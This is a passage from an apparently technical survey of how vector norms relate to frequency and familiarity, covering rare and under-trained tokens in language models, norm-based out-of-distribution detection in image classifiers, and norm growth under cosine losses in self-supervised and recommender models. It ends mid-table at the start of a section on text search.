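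A token that never occurs gets only the pushes. Gao and colleagues analysed this case in 2019, and the blog post *How word frequency affects language models* explains their argument. Hold everything in the model fixed except the unused token's output vector. The part of the loss that depends on w is then, at each position,

log( e^(h · w) + C )

where C comes from the scores of all the other tokens. The loss falls whenever h · w falls. A language model's features tend to crowd into one part of the space, so there is very probably some direction for w that makes h · w negative for every one of them. Moving w further in that direction always lowers the loss, so no length is ever the best one. Gao and colleagues show that the effect fades gradually as tokens become more frequent, so it applies to rare tokens too.

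The pushes alone would therefore give an unused token a long output vector. Under plain gradient descent the growth soon slows, because each push is proportional to the token's predicted probability p, and p becomes ten times smaller when the token's score drops by 2.3 points. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, compensates for small gradients, so a steady push that is a thousand times weaker moves the vector almost as far. This may be why Menon and colleagues, working with photographs, found that common classes sometimes had the shorter vectors under Adam.

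The input vector of "skiff" gets a gradient update only when the word appears in the training text, which happens ten times per pass through it. Between these updates, the vector shrinks towards zero if the training program applies weight decay to the whole embedding table. Otherwise, it keeps much of its random initial value.

### Traces of the random start

In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) argued that random initialization explains much of the difference between the vectors of rare and common words. They examined word2vec vectors trained on Google News and the vectors of an English-to-German translation Transformer. On average, the vectors of common words, defined as the most frequent 20% of each vocabulary, moved twice as far during training as those of rare words. They concluded that the vectors of rare words stay close to their starting points near zero, as Oyama and colleagues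 later did for briefly trained skip-gram vectors.

This is compatible with words like "the" having short word2vec vectors, because the few hundred most common words barely affect an average over a fifth of the vocabulary.

Gong and colleagues were more concerned with the directions of word vectors than with their lengths. They found the nearest neighbours of sampled words by cosine similarity. More than 90% of the neighbours of rare words were also rare, and usually unrelated in meaning. The neighbours of "Peking" included "quickest" and "multicellular", while "Beijing" was far away.

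Their remedy adds a second small network, which learns to tell popular words from rare ones from their vectors alone. The word vectors are trained both to do well at the main task and to make this network misclassify them. In skip-gram, this raised the rank correlation with human similarity ratings from 52.7 to 58.1 on a rare-word test, and by about three points on two ordinary tests. In translation, BLEU rose from 27.30 to 28.36 for English–German and from 33.12 to 33.97 for German–English. Putting weight decay on the vectors instead lowered BLEU to 26.76 and 32.52. The second network can use length, direction or both to identify rare words, so these gains don't show how much harm short vectors did.

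Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) give more direct evidence about the random start in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*. They used 339 copies of two open models, Pythia (12 billion parameters) and OLMo (7 billion), saved at different points in training. They divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency, measured the distance between every pair of words within each group, and checked how closely the pattern of distances at each stage matched the final pattern.

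The 100 most common words settled first, and their final pattern had no correlation with their random start, while the patterns of the less common groups still had some. Even those groups contained only common words. The experiment didn't include rarer words like "skiff", which presumably keep more of their random start. Each appearance in the text changed a less common word more than a common one, which partly made up for its fewer appearances.

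Papadimitriou and Prince found that similarities in meaning had mostly settled about 15% of the way through training, but the vectors kept moving. The word pairs that drew closest together after that were rare technical nouns and their plurals. They measured distance by the rank order of a vector's entries, which ignores length, so their results show when directions settle but not what happens to norms.

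### A proof that common words get long vectors

In *Feature Collapse*, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2024) proved a link between word frequency and vector norm for a small artificial task. A network classifies fixed-length "sentences" whose words belong to a few concepts, such as vegetable, dairy and meat. Replacing a word with another of the same concept never changes the right answer, so an ideal network would give "carrot" and "leek" the same vector.

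The network looks up a vector for each word and passes the vectors to a single layer that scores the classes. It can apply layer normalisation in between, which subtracts a vector's mean from each entry and divides the results by their standard deviation. Laurent and colleagues took the limit of very many training sentences and assumed that the task has certain symmetries. This let them derive formulas for the trained weights and compare the vectors of interchangeable words.

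Interchangeable words get the same vector with layer normalisation but not without it, because without it common words get large vectors and rare words get small ones. In the experiments, the networks that gave interchangeable words the same vector were also the ones that classified new sentences well.

A simplified calculation, which is not their proof, shows how such a difference can arise. Suppose that lengthening a word's vector makes the network surer of its answers, so that the loss on sentences containing the word is e^(−r) for a vector of length r. Suppose also that training penalises length by (λ/2) × r², as weight decay does. If the word occurs in a share p of the sentences, the total cost is

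p × e^(−r) + (λ/2) × r²

which is lowest when r × e^r = p/λ. If p/λ is 100, the best length is about 3.4. For a word that is a hundred times rarer, it is about 0.57. Both words pay the same price for length, but the common word gets the benefit more often.

Layer normalisation removes the benefit of scaling up a vector. It turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (−1, 1), so the longer vector can't make the network's predictions more confident.

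Real language models fall between the two cases. Many normalise the input to each layer but add the layer's output to an unnormalised running total, so the length of an input vector still affects how much the token contributes relative to what the layers add. The models compute scores for the next token using unnormalised output vectors.

### Weight decay and the loss on rare tokens

Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, tested whether stronger weight decay harms rare tokens. They trained OpenELM models with 270 million and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen2 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion, on IMDB film reviews. They used a vocabulary of 32,005 tokens, varied the weight decay from 0 to 2, and ran each setting five times with different random starts.

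They computed the loss in two ways. The ordinary average counts every position in the text equally, so common tokens dominate it. The balanced average first computes the mean loss for each distinct token and then averages those means, so a token that occurs twice counts as much as "the". The table gives both for the training text:

| Weight decay | Ordinary loss | Balanced loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
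| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

At a decay of 1.0, the ordinary loss was a third higher than with no decay and the balanced loss was about two and a half times as high, so someone who watched only the ordinary loss could miss most of the damage. Prediction accuracy hardly changed, even in the balanced version, which fell from 98.80% to 98.71%.

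These models had largely memorised their training text. With 25,000 reviews and 10,000 steps of 64 sequences each, every review appeared about 26 times. A loss of 0.051 corresponds to a probability of 95% for the right token, which no model could reach on new text. The experiment therefore shows that decay makes rare tokens harder to memorise, but not how well the models would predict rare tokens in new reviews, where less memorising might even help.

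Pinto and colleagues explain their result with a theory that involves norms, though they didn't measure norms either. The theory treats the features as free parameters, as if the network could produce any features for any text, and penalises the size of both features and output vectors. At the best solution, more frequent tokens have longer output vectors. The model doesn't learn to predict tokens at or below a certain count, because the features of the contexts where they are the right answer shrink to zero. If the two penalties have the same strength λ and the text has N positions, this cut-off is about (λN)². With a million positions and λ = 0.000005, it is 25 occurrences, and doubling λ raises it to 100.

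The theory assumes that each vector has at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. No practical language model comes close to this, so the cut-off can't be used to predict which tokens a real model will neglect. The theory also describes the best possible solution, not how training reaches it. The direct effect of decay in these runs was modest: at the learning rates Pinto and colleagues used, a decay of 1.0 would shorten a vector that got no other updates by about 22% over the whole run, and a decay of 0.1 by about 2.5%.

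### Models where common tokens may have shorter vectors

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) write in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* that tokens with smaller input norms tend to be more frequent, the reverse of the pattern in translation models. They studied how well text embedding models handle numbers, and plotted the stored vectors of number tokens in one model built for finance. Small numbers like 1 and 2, and some large ones like 1800 and 2000, had shorter vectors than those in between.

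That would fit if 1800 and 2000 are common because they are also years. But the paper takes the rule from two earlier studies, from 2020 and 2022, and does not count tokens. It uses the norm to estimate frequency and finds that the models do no better on the supposedly frequent numbers. If the norm is a poor guide to frequency in some of these models, that result is weak evidence about whether models do better on numbers they have seen often.

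The reversal is still plausible, because the causes already described don't all work in the same direction. BERT ties its input and output vectors, so a rare token's shared vector gets the constant pushes that Gao and colleagues described and could grow long. BERT also applies layer normalisation soon after input lookup, so training gains less from lengthening the vectors of common tokens. Tying alone can't explain the reversal, since the translation models in which rare tokens had short vectors were also tied.

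The optimiser may also affect the norm. When a token reappears after many thousands of steps, Adam's record of its recent gradients has decayed almost to zero, and Adam divides by that record. With the usual settings, a single gradient moves each entry of the input vector by about 32 times the learning rate in total, however small the gradient was. For a token that appears at every step, each entry moves by at most about one learning rate per step, and the updates partly cancel. A moderately rare token can therefore end up with a longer vector than a common one, unless weight decay removes the extra length between appearances.

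Training programs also differ in how they apply weight decay. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that some exempt the token vectors, some shrink only the vectors of tokens in the current batch, and some shrink all of them. They knew of no systematic comparison of these choices in recent large models. Without one, nobody can say which cause determines whether norm rises or falls with frequency in a particular model.

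Studies of BERT's features, which it computes anew for each sentence, disagree too. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) cites one study in which a word's average feature norm was correlated with its frequency and another that found a negative correlation. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing the average norm of a word's features with the norm of their average, which is smaller when the features point in different directions.

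Yamagiwa and Shimodaira computed the average squared norm of each token's features and the squared norm of its average feature on about 739,000 sentences from books. In the middle layer of BERT, the average squared norm hardly changed with frequency. The squared norm of the average feature fell as frequency rose, because common tokens appear in more varied contexts and their features point in more varied directions. For example, "once" and "winked" had average squared norms of 494 and 486, but the squared norms of their average features were 240 and 405. BERT normalises the output of every layer, which keeps feature norms nearly constant, so measuring them can't test claims about its stored vectors. GPT-2 normalises at a different point, and its feature norms varied more.

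### Tokens that hardly occur in training

The link between frequency and norm is clearest for the rarest tokens. Developers usually build the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, before training the model and on a different, smaller collection of text. A string that is common in that collection can be almost absent from the model's training text. The model then gets almost no training on that token and can behave strangely when a user types it. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

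Land and Bartolo looked for such tokens in a range of models. In untied models, they ranked tokens by the norm of the input vector, shortest first. In tied models, they used the output vectors, because unused tokens all get similar training updates there and their vectors end up pointing in similar directions. They averaged the vectors of known unused tokens and ranked the other tokens by cosine similarity to that average. They then took the most suspicious 2% and asked the model to repeat each token, using several prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt.

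The developers of OLMo v1.7 supplied its token counts, so the ranking could be checked against the training data. The input norm rose with the number of occurrences across all frequencies, not only among the rarest tokens. Tests of all 49,575 tokens in the vocabulary confirmed 191, of which 175 were in the 2% ranked most suspicious.

The same method was less straightforward in other models because of weight decay. Unused tokens in OLMo v1.7 have norms near zero because decay applies to the whole embedding table. In Pythia and the related GPT-NeoX, decay affects only vectors in use, so unused tokens keep a short but clearly non-zero vector. The first version of OLMo had no decay on these vectors, so Land and Bartolo had to use output vectors instead.

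Comparing models that share a tokeniser shows that the problem lies in the match between the two collections of text, because the tokens are the same and only the training text differs:

| Model | Tokeniser | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 999 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX's | 993 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 993 | 178 |
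| Llama 2 7B | its own | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,966 | 2,450 |

Pythia was trained on the same collection as its tokeniser and has very few under-trained tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed under-trained tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

### What token norms reveal about gpt-oss

A low norm can also show what a company left out of its training data. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025 without listing their training text. The *gpt-oss* model card mentions trillions of tokens and a vocabulary of 201,088. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) plots the norms of the token vectors and finds about 936 tokens clustered around a norm of 2 and some others above 200.

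The cluster includes reserved tokens and the eleven byte values from F5 to FF in hexadecimal. Those bytes never occur in correctly encoded text, so the model can't have learned them from ordinary documents. The cluster therefore very likely consists of untrained tokens.

The long vectors are harder to interpret. Some belong to common words such as "The" (233) and " code" (244). Others belong to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites, or to Abkhaz words, at about 200. Finke asked three versions of GPT-5 and two of gpt-oss to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms, four times each. The models translated some reliably, and Finke concluded that those phrases had been in the training data and that the ones the models didn't recognise probably had not.

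The norms don't support that second conclusion. All five models failed every time on a Chinese lottery phrase whose vector has a norm of 208, about a hundred times that of the untrained cluster. If the vectors of unused tokens shrink to a norm of 2, something must have updated this one. The phrase may have occurred a few times, too few for the models to learn what it means, and Adam's large steps for rare tokens could have made its vector this long. Readers of the article also objected that its reasoning assumes a particular kind of weight decay and separate input and output tables. In gpt-oss, a very short vector is good evidence that a token was missing from training, but a long one doesn't show that the token was common or that the model understands it.

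### Names, dialects and small languages

Many untrained tokens are pieces of names. A tokeniser builds long tokens by repeatedly merging shorter ones and keeps the intermediate pieces. Rakuten 7B, a model extended for Japanese, has a barely trained token for the last four characters of the name of Waseda University. The fragment is rare because the full name has its own token. The same happens in GPT-2 with " TheNitrome", a piece of the user name "TheNitromeFan".

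Tokenisers split most unusual surnames into subword units, so each unit can have a well-trained vector even when the model has no information about the person. Token norms can't detect that kind of rarity.

The evidence for dialects is a handful of odd cases. The vocabulary of StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, includes barely trained tokens related to Swiss German dialects, such as "Ostschwizertütsch". Land and Bartolo traced them to one programmer's file of solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect. A dialect's presence in the vocabulary therefore doesn't show whether the model learned any of it.

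The concern is strongest for small languages. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the training text as mostly English, but the models use nearly the same tokeniser as the company's multilingual products. Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". Because the meanings are close, the model had probably learned something about the Abkhaz word without learning to spell it. Such swaps would make a system unreliable for Abkhaz speakers, though a single example can't show how often they happen.

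Land and Bartolo's test may also overcount undertrained tokens outside English. Some models translate a foreign word instead of repeating it, and the word would then be confirmed as undertrained even if the model knew it well. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary was severely undertrained, and many of those tokens were fragments of code or web pages that few users would type.

Pinto and colleagues suggest that neglecting rare tokens favours the language of majority groups, but they tested only English film reviews. None of these studies measured how token norms relate to a model's performance on whole sentences in a dialect or a small language. If a norm is low because the training text lacked the word, lengthening the vector wouldn't help, since the model would still have no information about the word's meaning. Land and Bartolo instead recommend building the tokeniser from text that represents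 the training data, and checking for undertrained tokens after a small test run, before the main training.

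## Unfamiliar images, 2020–2026: low norms under classification and cosine losses

A token that never occurs in the training text can end up with a very short stored vector. Similarly, an image network often computes a short feature for a photograph of something absent from its training data. For example, a network trained to classify animals and vehicles may give a house number a shorter feature than a cat, even if both pictures are equally sharp.

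A classifier needs a warning sign for unfamiliar images because the softmax function always divides all the probability among the classes it was trained on. A medical classifier shown a disease missing from its training data still outputs one of the diseases it was trained on, and may do so with high confidence. Researchers call the task of spotting these inputs out-of-distribution detection. A detector computes a score for each image and rejects images that score below a threshold.

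The usual test sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measures the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. A random score would let through 95% of the unfamiliar images. Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one, so a random score would get 50%.

### The last layer can mislead

An image network processes a picture in a series of blocks. The early blocks respond to edges and simple patterns, and the later ones to objects and their parts. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) measured the norm of each block's output, counting only positive entries.

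In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images often had large norms in the last block. Norms in the block before it separated familiar and unfamiliar images much better. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the softmax loss, which favors large features in the last block because they produce near-certain predictions.

To choose a block without collecting unfamiliar images, they cut each training photograph into nine squares and shuffled them. A shuffled cat keeps most of its colours and edges but is no longer recognisable as a cat. They then picked the block where the norm of the original photograph was largest relative to that of the shuffled one. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that passed, averaged over several test collections, so lower is better:

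| Training images | Network | Chosen block | Norm of chosen block | Highest softmax probability | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | second to last | 25.7 | 50.6 | 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN28 | second to last | 13.5 | 41.5 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | third to last | 39.3 | 64.8 | 46.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | second to last | 35.5 | 67.0 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | last | 27.6 | 68.8 | 53.5 |
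| ImageNet | MobileNetV3 | last | 35.6 | 68.1 | 49.4 |

The norm detected unfamiliar images better than the softmax probability in every network, and better than the best other method in every network except ResNet50. Each block in ResNet50 applies batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages from the training data, before adding its output to its input. Yu and colleagues think this inflates the norms of unfamiliar images. When they moved batch normalisation to the start of each block in ResNet18, the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones fell from 25.7% to 21.0%.

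Results varied widely between collections. With ResNet18, only 7% of house numbers passed as familiar, compared with 26% for the best other method. But 63% of the photographs in Places365, a collection of scenes, passed, compared with 44% for the best other method. Yu and colleagues attribute this to visual complexity. A plain image activates few of the network's pattern detectors and gets a low norm in most blocks, while a busy image has many edges and gets a high norm in the early blocks. So the norm partly measures how visually complex an image is. A plain photograph of a familiar object could be rejected for the same reason, and in their examples from VGG16, low-quality familiar images did get low norms.

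Some of the apparent mistakes were correct, because a few of the "unfamiliar" test images contained things the network had learned, such as king penguins and honeycomb.

### The norm as a hidden confidence score

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed an explanation for why unfamiliar images get low norms. Their norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, so (3, 4) has norm 7 instead of the Euclidean 5. In the many networks that replace negative entries with zero, this is the sum of the entries.

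Suppose an image has the feature (3, 0, 2, 0), and each class vector is reduced to signs by replacing its positive entries with +1 and the others with −1. If the vector for "cat" becomes (+1, −1, +1, −1), its score is 3 + 2 = 5, which equals the L1 norm of the feature. If the vector for "truck" becomes (−1, +1, +1, −1), its score is −3 + 2 = −1. No pattern of +1s and −1s can score higher than 5, and a class reaches that maximum when it has +1 at every nonzero entry of the feature, as "cat" does.

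Park and colleagues call this simplified classifier a hidden classifier and show that one exists at every layer. Ordinary training aligns the active entries of a feature with the positive entries of the correct class vector. As the alignment improves, the feature's norm approaches the hidden classifier's highest score, which measures the classifier's confidence. Classifiers are usually less confident about unfamiliar images, so those images should have lower norms. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between the norm and the highest score did shrink during training.

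The argument is weaker for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, because the norm can't be lower than the hidden classifier's highest score but can be much higher. Suppose an unfamiliar image has the feature (2, 2, 1, 1). The hidden classifier gives both "cat" and "truck" a score of 0, yet the norm is 6, higher than the cat image's 5. Low confidence produces a low norm only if the unfamiliar image doesn't activate entries for several classes at once.

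Park and colleagues correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of active entries, a score they call the negative-aware norm (NAN). The familiar feature then scores 5/2 = 2.5 and the unfamiliar one 6/4 = 1.5. The ordinary norm, which squares the entries, also ranks these two correctly, at 3.6 and 3.2, so conclusions can depend on which norm is used.

The correction mattered most in a large network trained on ImageNet, where the plain sum had an AUROC of 58.0% and let 95.2% of unfamiliar images pass, no better than a random score would. NAN raised the AUROC to 92.3% and reduced the share that passed to 31.6%. On CIFAR-10, where the plain sum already did well, the correction raised the AUROC from 92.4% to 94.9%.

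### Labels need not mean anything

If the norm measures the confidence of a hidden classifier, the classes shouldn't have to be meaningful. Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of labels:

- the real categories
- a separate class for every image
- a separate class for every image, with altered copies of the image added
- random labels from two classes
- one label for all the images.

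Training improved how well the norm separated the network's training images from unfamiliar ones under four of the five labelings, including the random labels. It did not help with the single label, which gave the network nothing to distinguish.

When networks were trained with random labels, or with a separate class for each image and no altered copies, the norm separated unfamiliar images from the training images much better than from new images of the same kinds. A network can memorise random labels, but doing so doesn't teach it to treat a new cat like the cats it has memorised. Depending on the training, a large norm can therefore mean that the network memorised a particular image or that it learned something general about that kind of image.

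### Where the norm fails

NAN did worst on Textures, a collection of close-up patterns that look very different from ordinary photographs. Its AUROC was 88.1%, compared with 97.0% for a method that measures an image's distance from clusters of training features. Park and colleagues attribute this to NAN being a kind of classifier confidence, which can be too high for images very unlike the training data.

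Yu and colleagues found the same collection among the easiest to detect. Only 20% of the textures passed as familiar when they used the second-to-last block of a ResNet-50, compared with 43% for NAN, which uses the last hidden layer of the same architecture. The two networks were trained differently, so the choice of layer may not explain the whole gap.

People can also produce images that activate a network strongly without showing anything recognisable. Yu and colleagues cite such images, along with photographs that attackers have altered to deceive a network, as evidence that unfamiliar inputs can activate its pattern detectors. If a network's layers only multiply by weights and set negative values to zero, multiplying every pixel value by ten multiplies the feature by ten, so an extremely bright image would get a very long feature. Normalisation and the fixed range of pixel values limit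 this effect in real networks, but patterns within that range could still produce long features.

Some detectors work better if they discard the norm. One common detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a feature is from the average features of the known classes, adjusted for how widely those features vary. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that this distance is strongly correlated with the norm in a recent image network, so an unfamiliar image can look familiar just because its feature is short. When the researchers halved the norms of unfamiliar features, the detector accepted all of them as familiar. Normalising the features greatly improved detection. The paper concludes that the link between short features and apparent familiarity contradicts basic assumptions of norm-based detectors such as NAN, which may need special training to work.

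A feature with a high norm can also cause a false alarm. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) trained a model to estimate how common each feature is, and points out that a perfect photograph of a cat could look unfamiliar because its norm is unusually high. Normalising the features first substantially improved detection of images very unlike the training data.

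Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the features of unfamiliar images concentrate around one point. They measured each image's distance from that point and flagged the close ones as unfamiliar. The norm measures distance from zero, so flagging images with low norms should work about as well if unfamiliar images gather near zero, and worse if they gather elsewhere.

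Combining distances with norms can also help. On the ImageNet tests, combining NAN with the clustering method and a third method that clips unusually large entries raised the average AUROC from 92.3% for NAN alone to 94.6%.

### Training that ignores the norm

Two groups found that the norm can become more useful for detecting unfamiliar images when training ignores it, as a cosine loss does. Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization*, normalised the features of standard image classifiers during training and removed that step afterwards. Familiar images then had long features, and the norm was a surprisingly good sign of the network's uncertainty. It worked much less well in networks trained without the normalisation. Regmi (2024), in *T2FNorm*, also normalised features during training but used the unnormalised ones to detect unfamiliar images,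 which improved detection without lowering accuracy on the known classes.

The softmax explanation from face recognition doesn't work for losses that ignore length, because it relies on training to lengthen the features of easy images directly. Under these losses, some other process must make the features of familiar images longer.

### The perpendicular gradient

Draganov and colleagues propose such a process for self-supervised learning, which trains a network on images without labels. The program makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give both copies embeddings with a high cosine similarity. SimCLR, a widely used method, also pushes the embeddings of different images apart. For an embedding z whose other copy has the embedding z′, its loss is

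loss = −cos(z, z′) + log( the sum over the other images k of e^cos(z, z_k) )

SimSiam, another method, only pulls the copies together and relies on other features of its design to stop all the embeddings from becoming identical.

Let r be the norm of z, and let φ be the angle between z and z′. If z moves sideways by a small distance s, it turns through an angle of about s / r. Turning it towards z′ by a small angle raises the cosine by about sin φ times that angle. The cosine therefore rises by sin φ / r for each unit of movement. Changing the length of z doesn't affect the cosine, so the gradient is perpendicular to z. Its size is

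sin φ / r

The part of SimCLR's loss that pushes images apart also depends only on cosines, so its gradient is perpendicular to the embedding z and shrinks as the norm r grows.

If training could move z freely, one step with a learning rate γ would move it sideways by γ × sin φ / r. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the new norm:

(new norm)² = r² + (γ × sin φ / r)²

The second term is never negative, so the embedding can't get shorter. For example, take a learning rate of 0.5 and an angle of 60°, and let only z move:

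| Norm before | Size of step | Norm after | Angle after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433 | 1.09 | 37° |
| 2 | 0.217 | 2.01 | 54° |
| 10 | 0.043 | 10.0001 | 59.8° |

The embedding of norm 10 barely grows or turns, so the step hardly improves it. A larger norm slows learning in two ways, because a longer embedding gets a smaller gradient and a step of a given size turns it less. Draganov and colleagues prove that one step improves cosine similarity by at most 2γ × sin² φ / r² when both embeddings have norm r and both move. Doubling the norms cuts this limit to a quarter.

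The same formula links norm to frequency. Suppose each update pairs an embedding with a new partner at an angle of 60°. After n updates, the fourth power of its norm has grown by about 2γ² × sin² φ × n, where γ is the learning rate and φ is the angle. Starting from norm 1 with a learning rate of 0.5, the norm is about 2.5 after 100 updates and about 5 after 1,600, so 16 times as many updates only double it. This weak effect depends on all updates being about equally strong, but in practice they weaken once an embedding points the right way.

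### Why shared weights weaken the argument

The derivation assumes that training can move each embedding independently. This is true of vectors stored in a table, but a network computes all image embeddings from the same weights, so changing the weights moves every embedding at once.

Suppose photographs A and B have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both with norm 1. A training step on A moves its embedding by 0.433 in a perpendicular direction, to (1, −0.433), which increases its norm to 1.09. If the photographs are similar enough that B's embedding moves half as far in the same direction, it ends up at about (0.6, 0.58), with a norm of 0.84. B's embedding gets shorter because the step points partly against it.

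In a SimSiam network trained without weight decay, the embeddings shrank over time. Draganov and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the shared weights.

*Theoretical Grounds for Popularity Bias in Two-Tower Models Trained with Cosine-Based Loss* (Atamanyuk, 2026) makes the objection more general. In a deep network, a gradient perpendicular to the embedding doesn't by itself make the embedding longer, because the change in the weights may move it in some other direction. Atamanyuk identifies conditions under which the embedding does move perpendicularly in recommender systems that use one network for users and another for items. These conditions include plain gradient descent on the item side. When all of them held, more frequent items reliably got longer vectors. When any of them failed, the movements were no longer perpendicular and followed no systematic pattern.

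Atamaniuk (2026), in *Orthogonal Norm Growth in Two-Tower Retrieval*, measured the effects of norm growth using MovieLens film ratings and Amazon book data. Popular items tended to have longer vectors, and ranking by the dot product recommended them more often than ranking with normalised item vectors. Changing the training so that updates to an item's own stored vector no longer immediately lengthened it reduced this extra exposure, but also made the recommendations worse. The norms therefore probably contained some useful information, or the change damaged something else that the system needed.

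So the perpendicular gradient is a good explanation of long vectors for items that have their own stored vector. It plausibly also tends to lengthen features computed from photographs, but the shared weights may weaken or cancel that effect, and only measurements can show whether it remains.

### Evidence that familiar images get longer embeddings

In a simulation, Draganov and colleagues trained a small network with a contrastive loss to group points from four artificial classes. Embeddings in crowded regions, where many similar points had pulled on them, tended to be longer. When the classes were made unequal, with half of the points in one class, a quarter in the next, and so on, the more common classes had longer embeddings on average. This simulation is the most direct test of frequency because the artificial classes did not differ in image quality. The network also had shared weights,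 but only two layers.

SimCLR and SimSiam were also trained on real photographs from CIFAR-10. On average, new CIFAR-10 images had slightly shorter embeddings than the training images, and CIFAR-100 images, which show other kinds of things, had much shorter ones. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the CIFAR-10 images had short embeddings.

This swap is evidence that the norm doesn't only measure how busy or clear a picture is. If CIFAR-100 images had shorter embeddings only because they were plainer or more blurred, they would have had shorter embeddings in both experiments.

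Draganov and colleagues also sorted the embeddings into 20 groups by norm and classified each image using the labels of the images whose embeddings had the most similar directions. Accuracy rose steadily with the norm for both methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class part of ImageNet. The classifier ignored the norm, so embeddings with higher norms must have had more reliable directions, as Ranjan and colleagues had found for faces.

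People also labelled images with long embeddings more reliably. In one set of labels, several annotators had labelled each training image, and their consensus was more often correct for images with long embeddings. In another, about 50 people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and they agreed more on those with long embeddings. These results can't separate familiarity from image quality, because people disagree about blurred or badly cropped pictures, and unusual views of an object may be both rare in training and hard to label.

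It is less clear why a completely new image should get a short embedding. A rare token's embedding can stay short because training seldom updates it, but this explanation doesn't apply to a new image, whose embedding was never updated in training. Draganov and colleagues describe the embeddings as a spiky ball, with long spikes where the known data lie. A new image that lands between the spikes would get a short embedding, but this describes the pattern without explaining it. They leave open what can be proved about the link between an embedding's norm and how much the image differs from the training data.

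They also measured norms at the layer where each method applies its loss, since their theory concerns that layer. Norms from an earlier layer might behave differently.

### Keeping the embeddings short

If long embeddings learn slowly, keeping them short should speed up training. Weight decay shortens them gradually, but it can't prevent long embeddings at the start. Draganov and colleagues therefore tried cut-initialisation, which divides all the network's starting weights by 3 for SimCLR and by 9 for SimSiam. Weight decay then keeps the embeddings short.

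They also tried a GradScale layer, which leaves the embeddings unchanged but multiplies each one's gradient by its norm r. This cancels the division by r, so the size of the gradient is sin φ whatever the norm. Training with the layer needed a lower learning rate and a longer warm-up, because without it the growing norms had slowed training as a falling learning rate does.

The table shows percentage accuracy after 500 passes over the training images. In the unbalanced CIFAR-10 set, the largest class has 5,000 images and the smallest about 130. The flower collection is naturally unbalanced.

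| Training images | SimCLR | SimCLR, cut weights | SimCLR, GradScale | SimSiam | SimSiam, cut weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.9 | 52.6 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | 59.4 | 60.9 | failed | 62.0 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | 56.5 | 61.1 | 61.3 | 47.0 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-100, unbalanced | 24.3 | 26.3 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 31.5 |
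| Flowers, unbalanced | 42.6 | 61.6 | 47.2 | 22.5 | 39.9 |

The gains were largest on the unbalanced datasets, where shrinking the initial weights raised SimSiam's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.0% to 61.7%. GradScale helped SimCLR on the smaller datasets, but with it, training failed to converge on ImageNet-100 and in methods that only pull embeddings together, such as SimSiam.

Draganov and colleagues think that unbalanced data destabilises training by making the norms vary more. However, their gradient formula gives short embeddings larger corrections, and images of rare classes tend to have short embeddings, so ordinary training should favour the rare classes somewhat. GradScale removes that advantage, yet accuracy rose when it was used. The results cover all classes together, so they don't show whether accuracy on the rare classes improved.

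Another possible explanation is that the unbalanced runs hadn't finished training. Both unbalanced CIFAR sets contain about 15,000 images instead of 50,000, so 500 passes give the network less than a third as many updates. Cutting the weights mostly speeds up early training. In a test of SimSiam with batches of 1,024 images, it raised accuracy from 32.6% to 44.3% after 100 passes but only from 61.3% to 61.5% after 500. Training on the unbalanced sets for longer would show how much of the gain lasts.

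### Norms in text search

A text search model can learn to use the norm instead of discarding it. In *Beyond the Unit Hypersphere*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) trained search models with each of the four ways of normalising queries and documents. The table gives their results for Contriever, which had already been trained for search, and for the same architecture starting from random weights. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the model ranks relevant documents in its top ten results.

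| Test | Normalise both | Query only | Document only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
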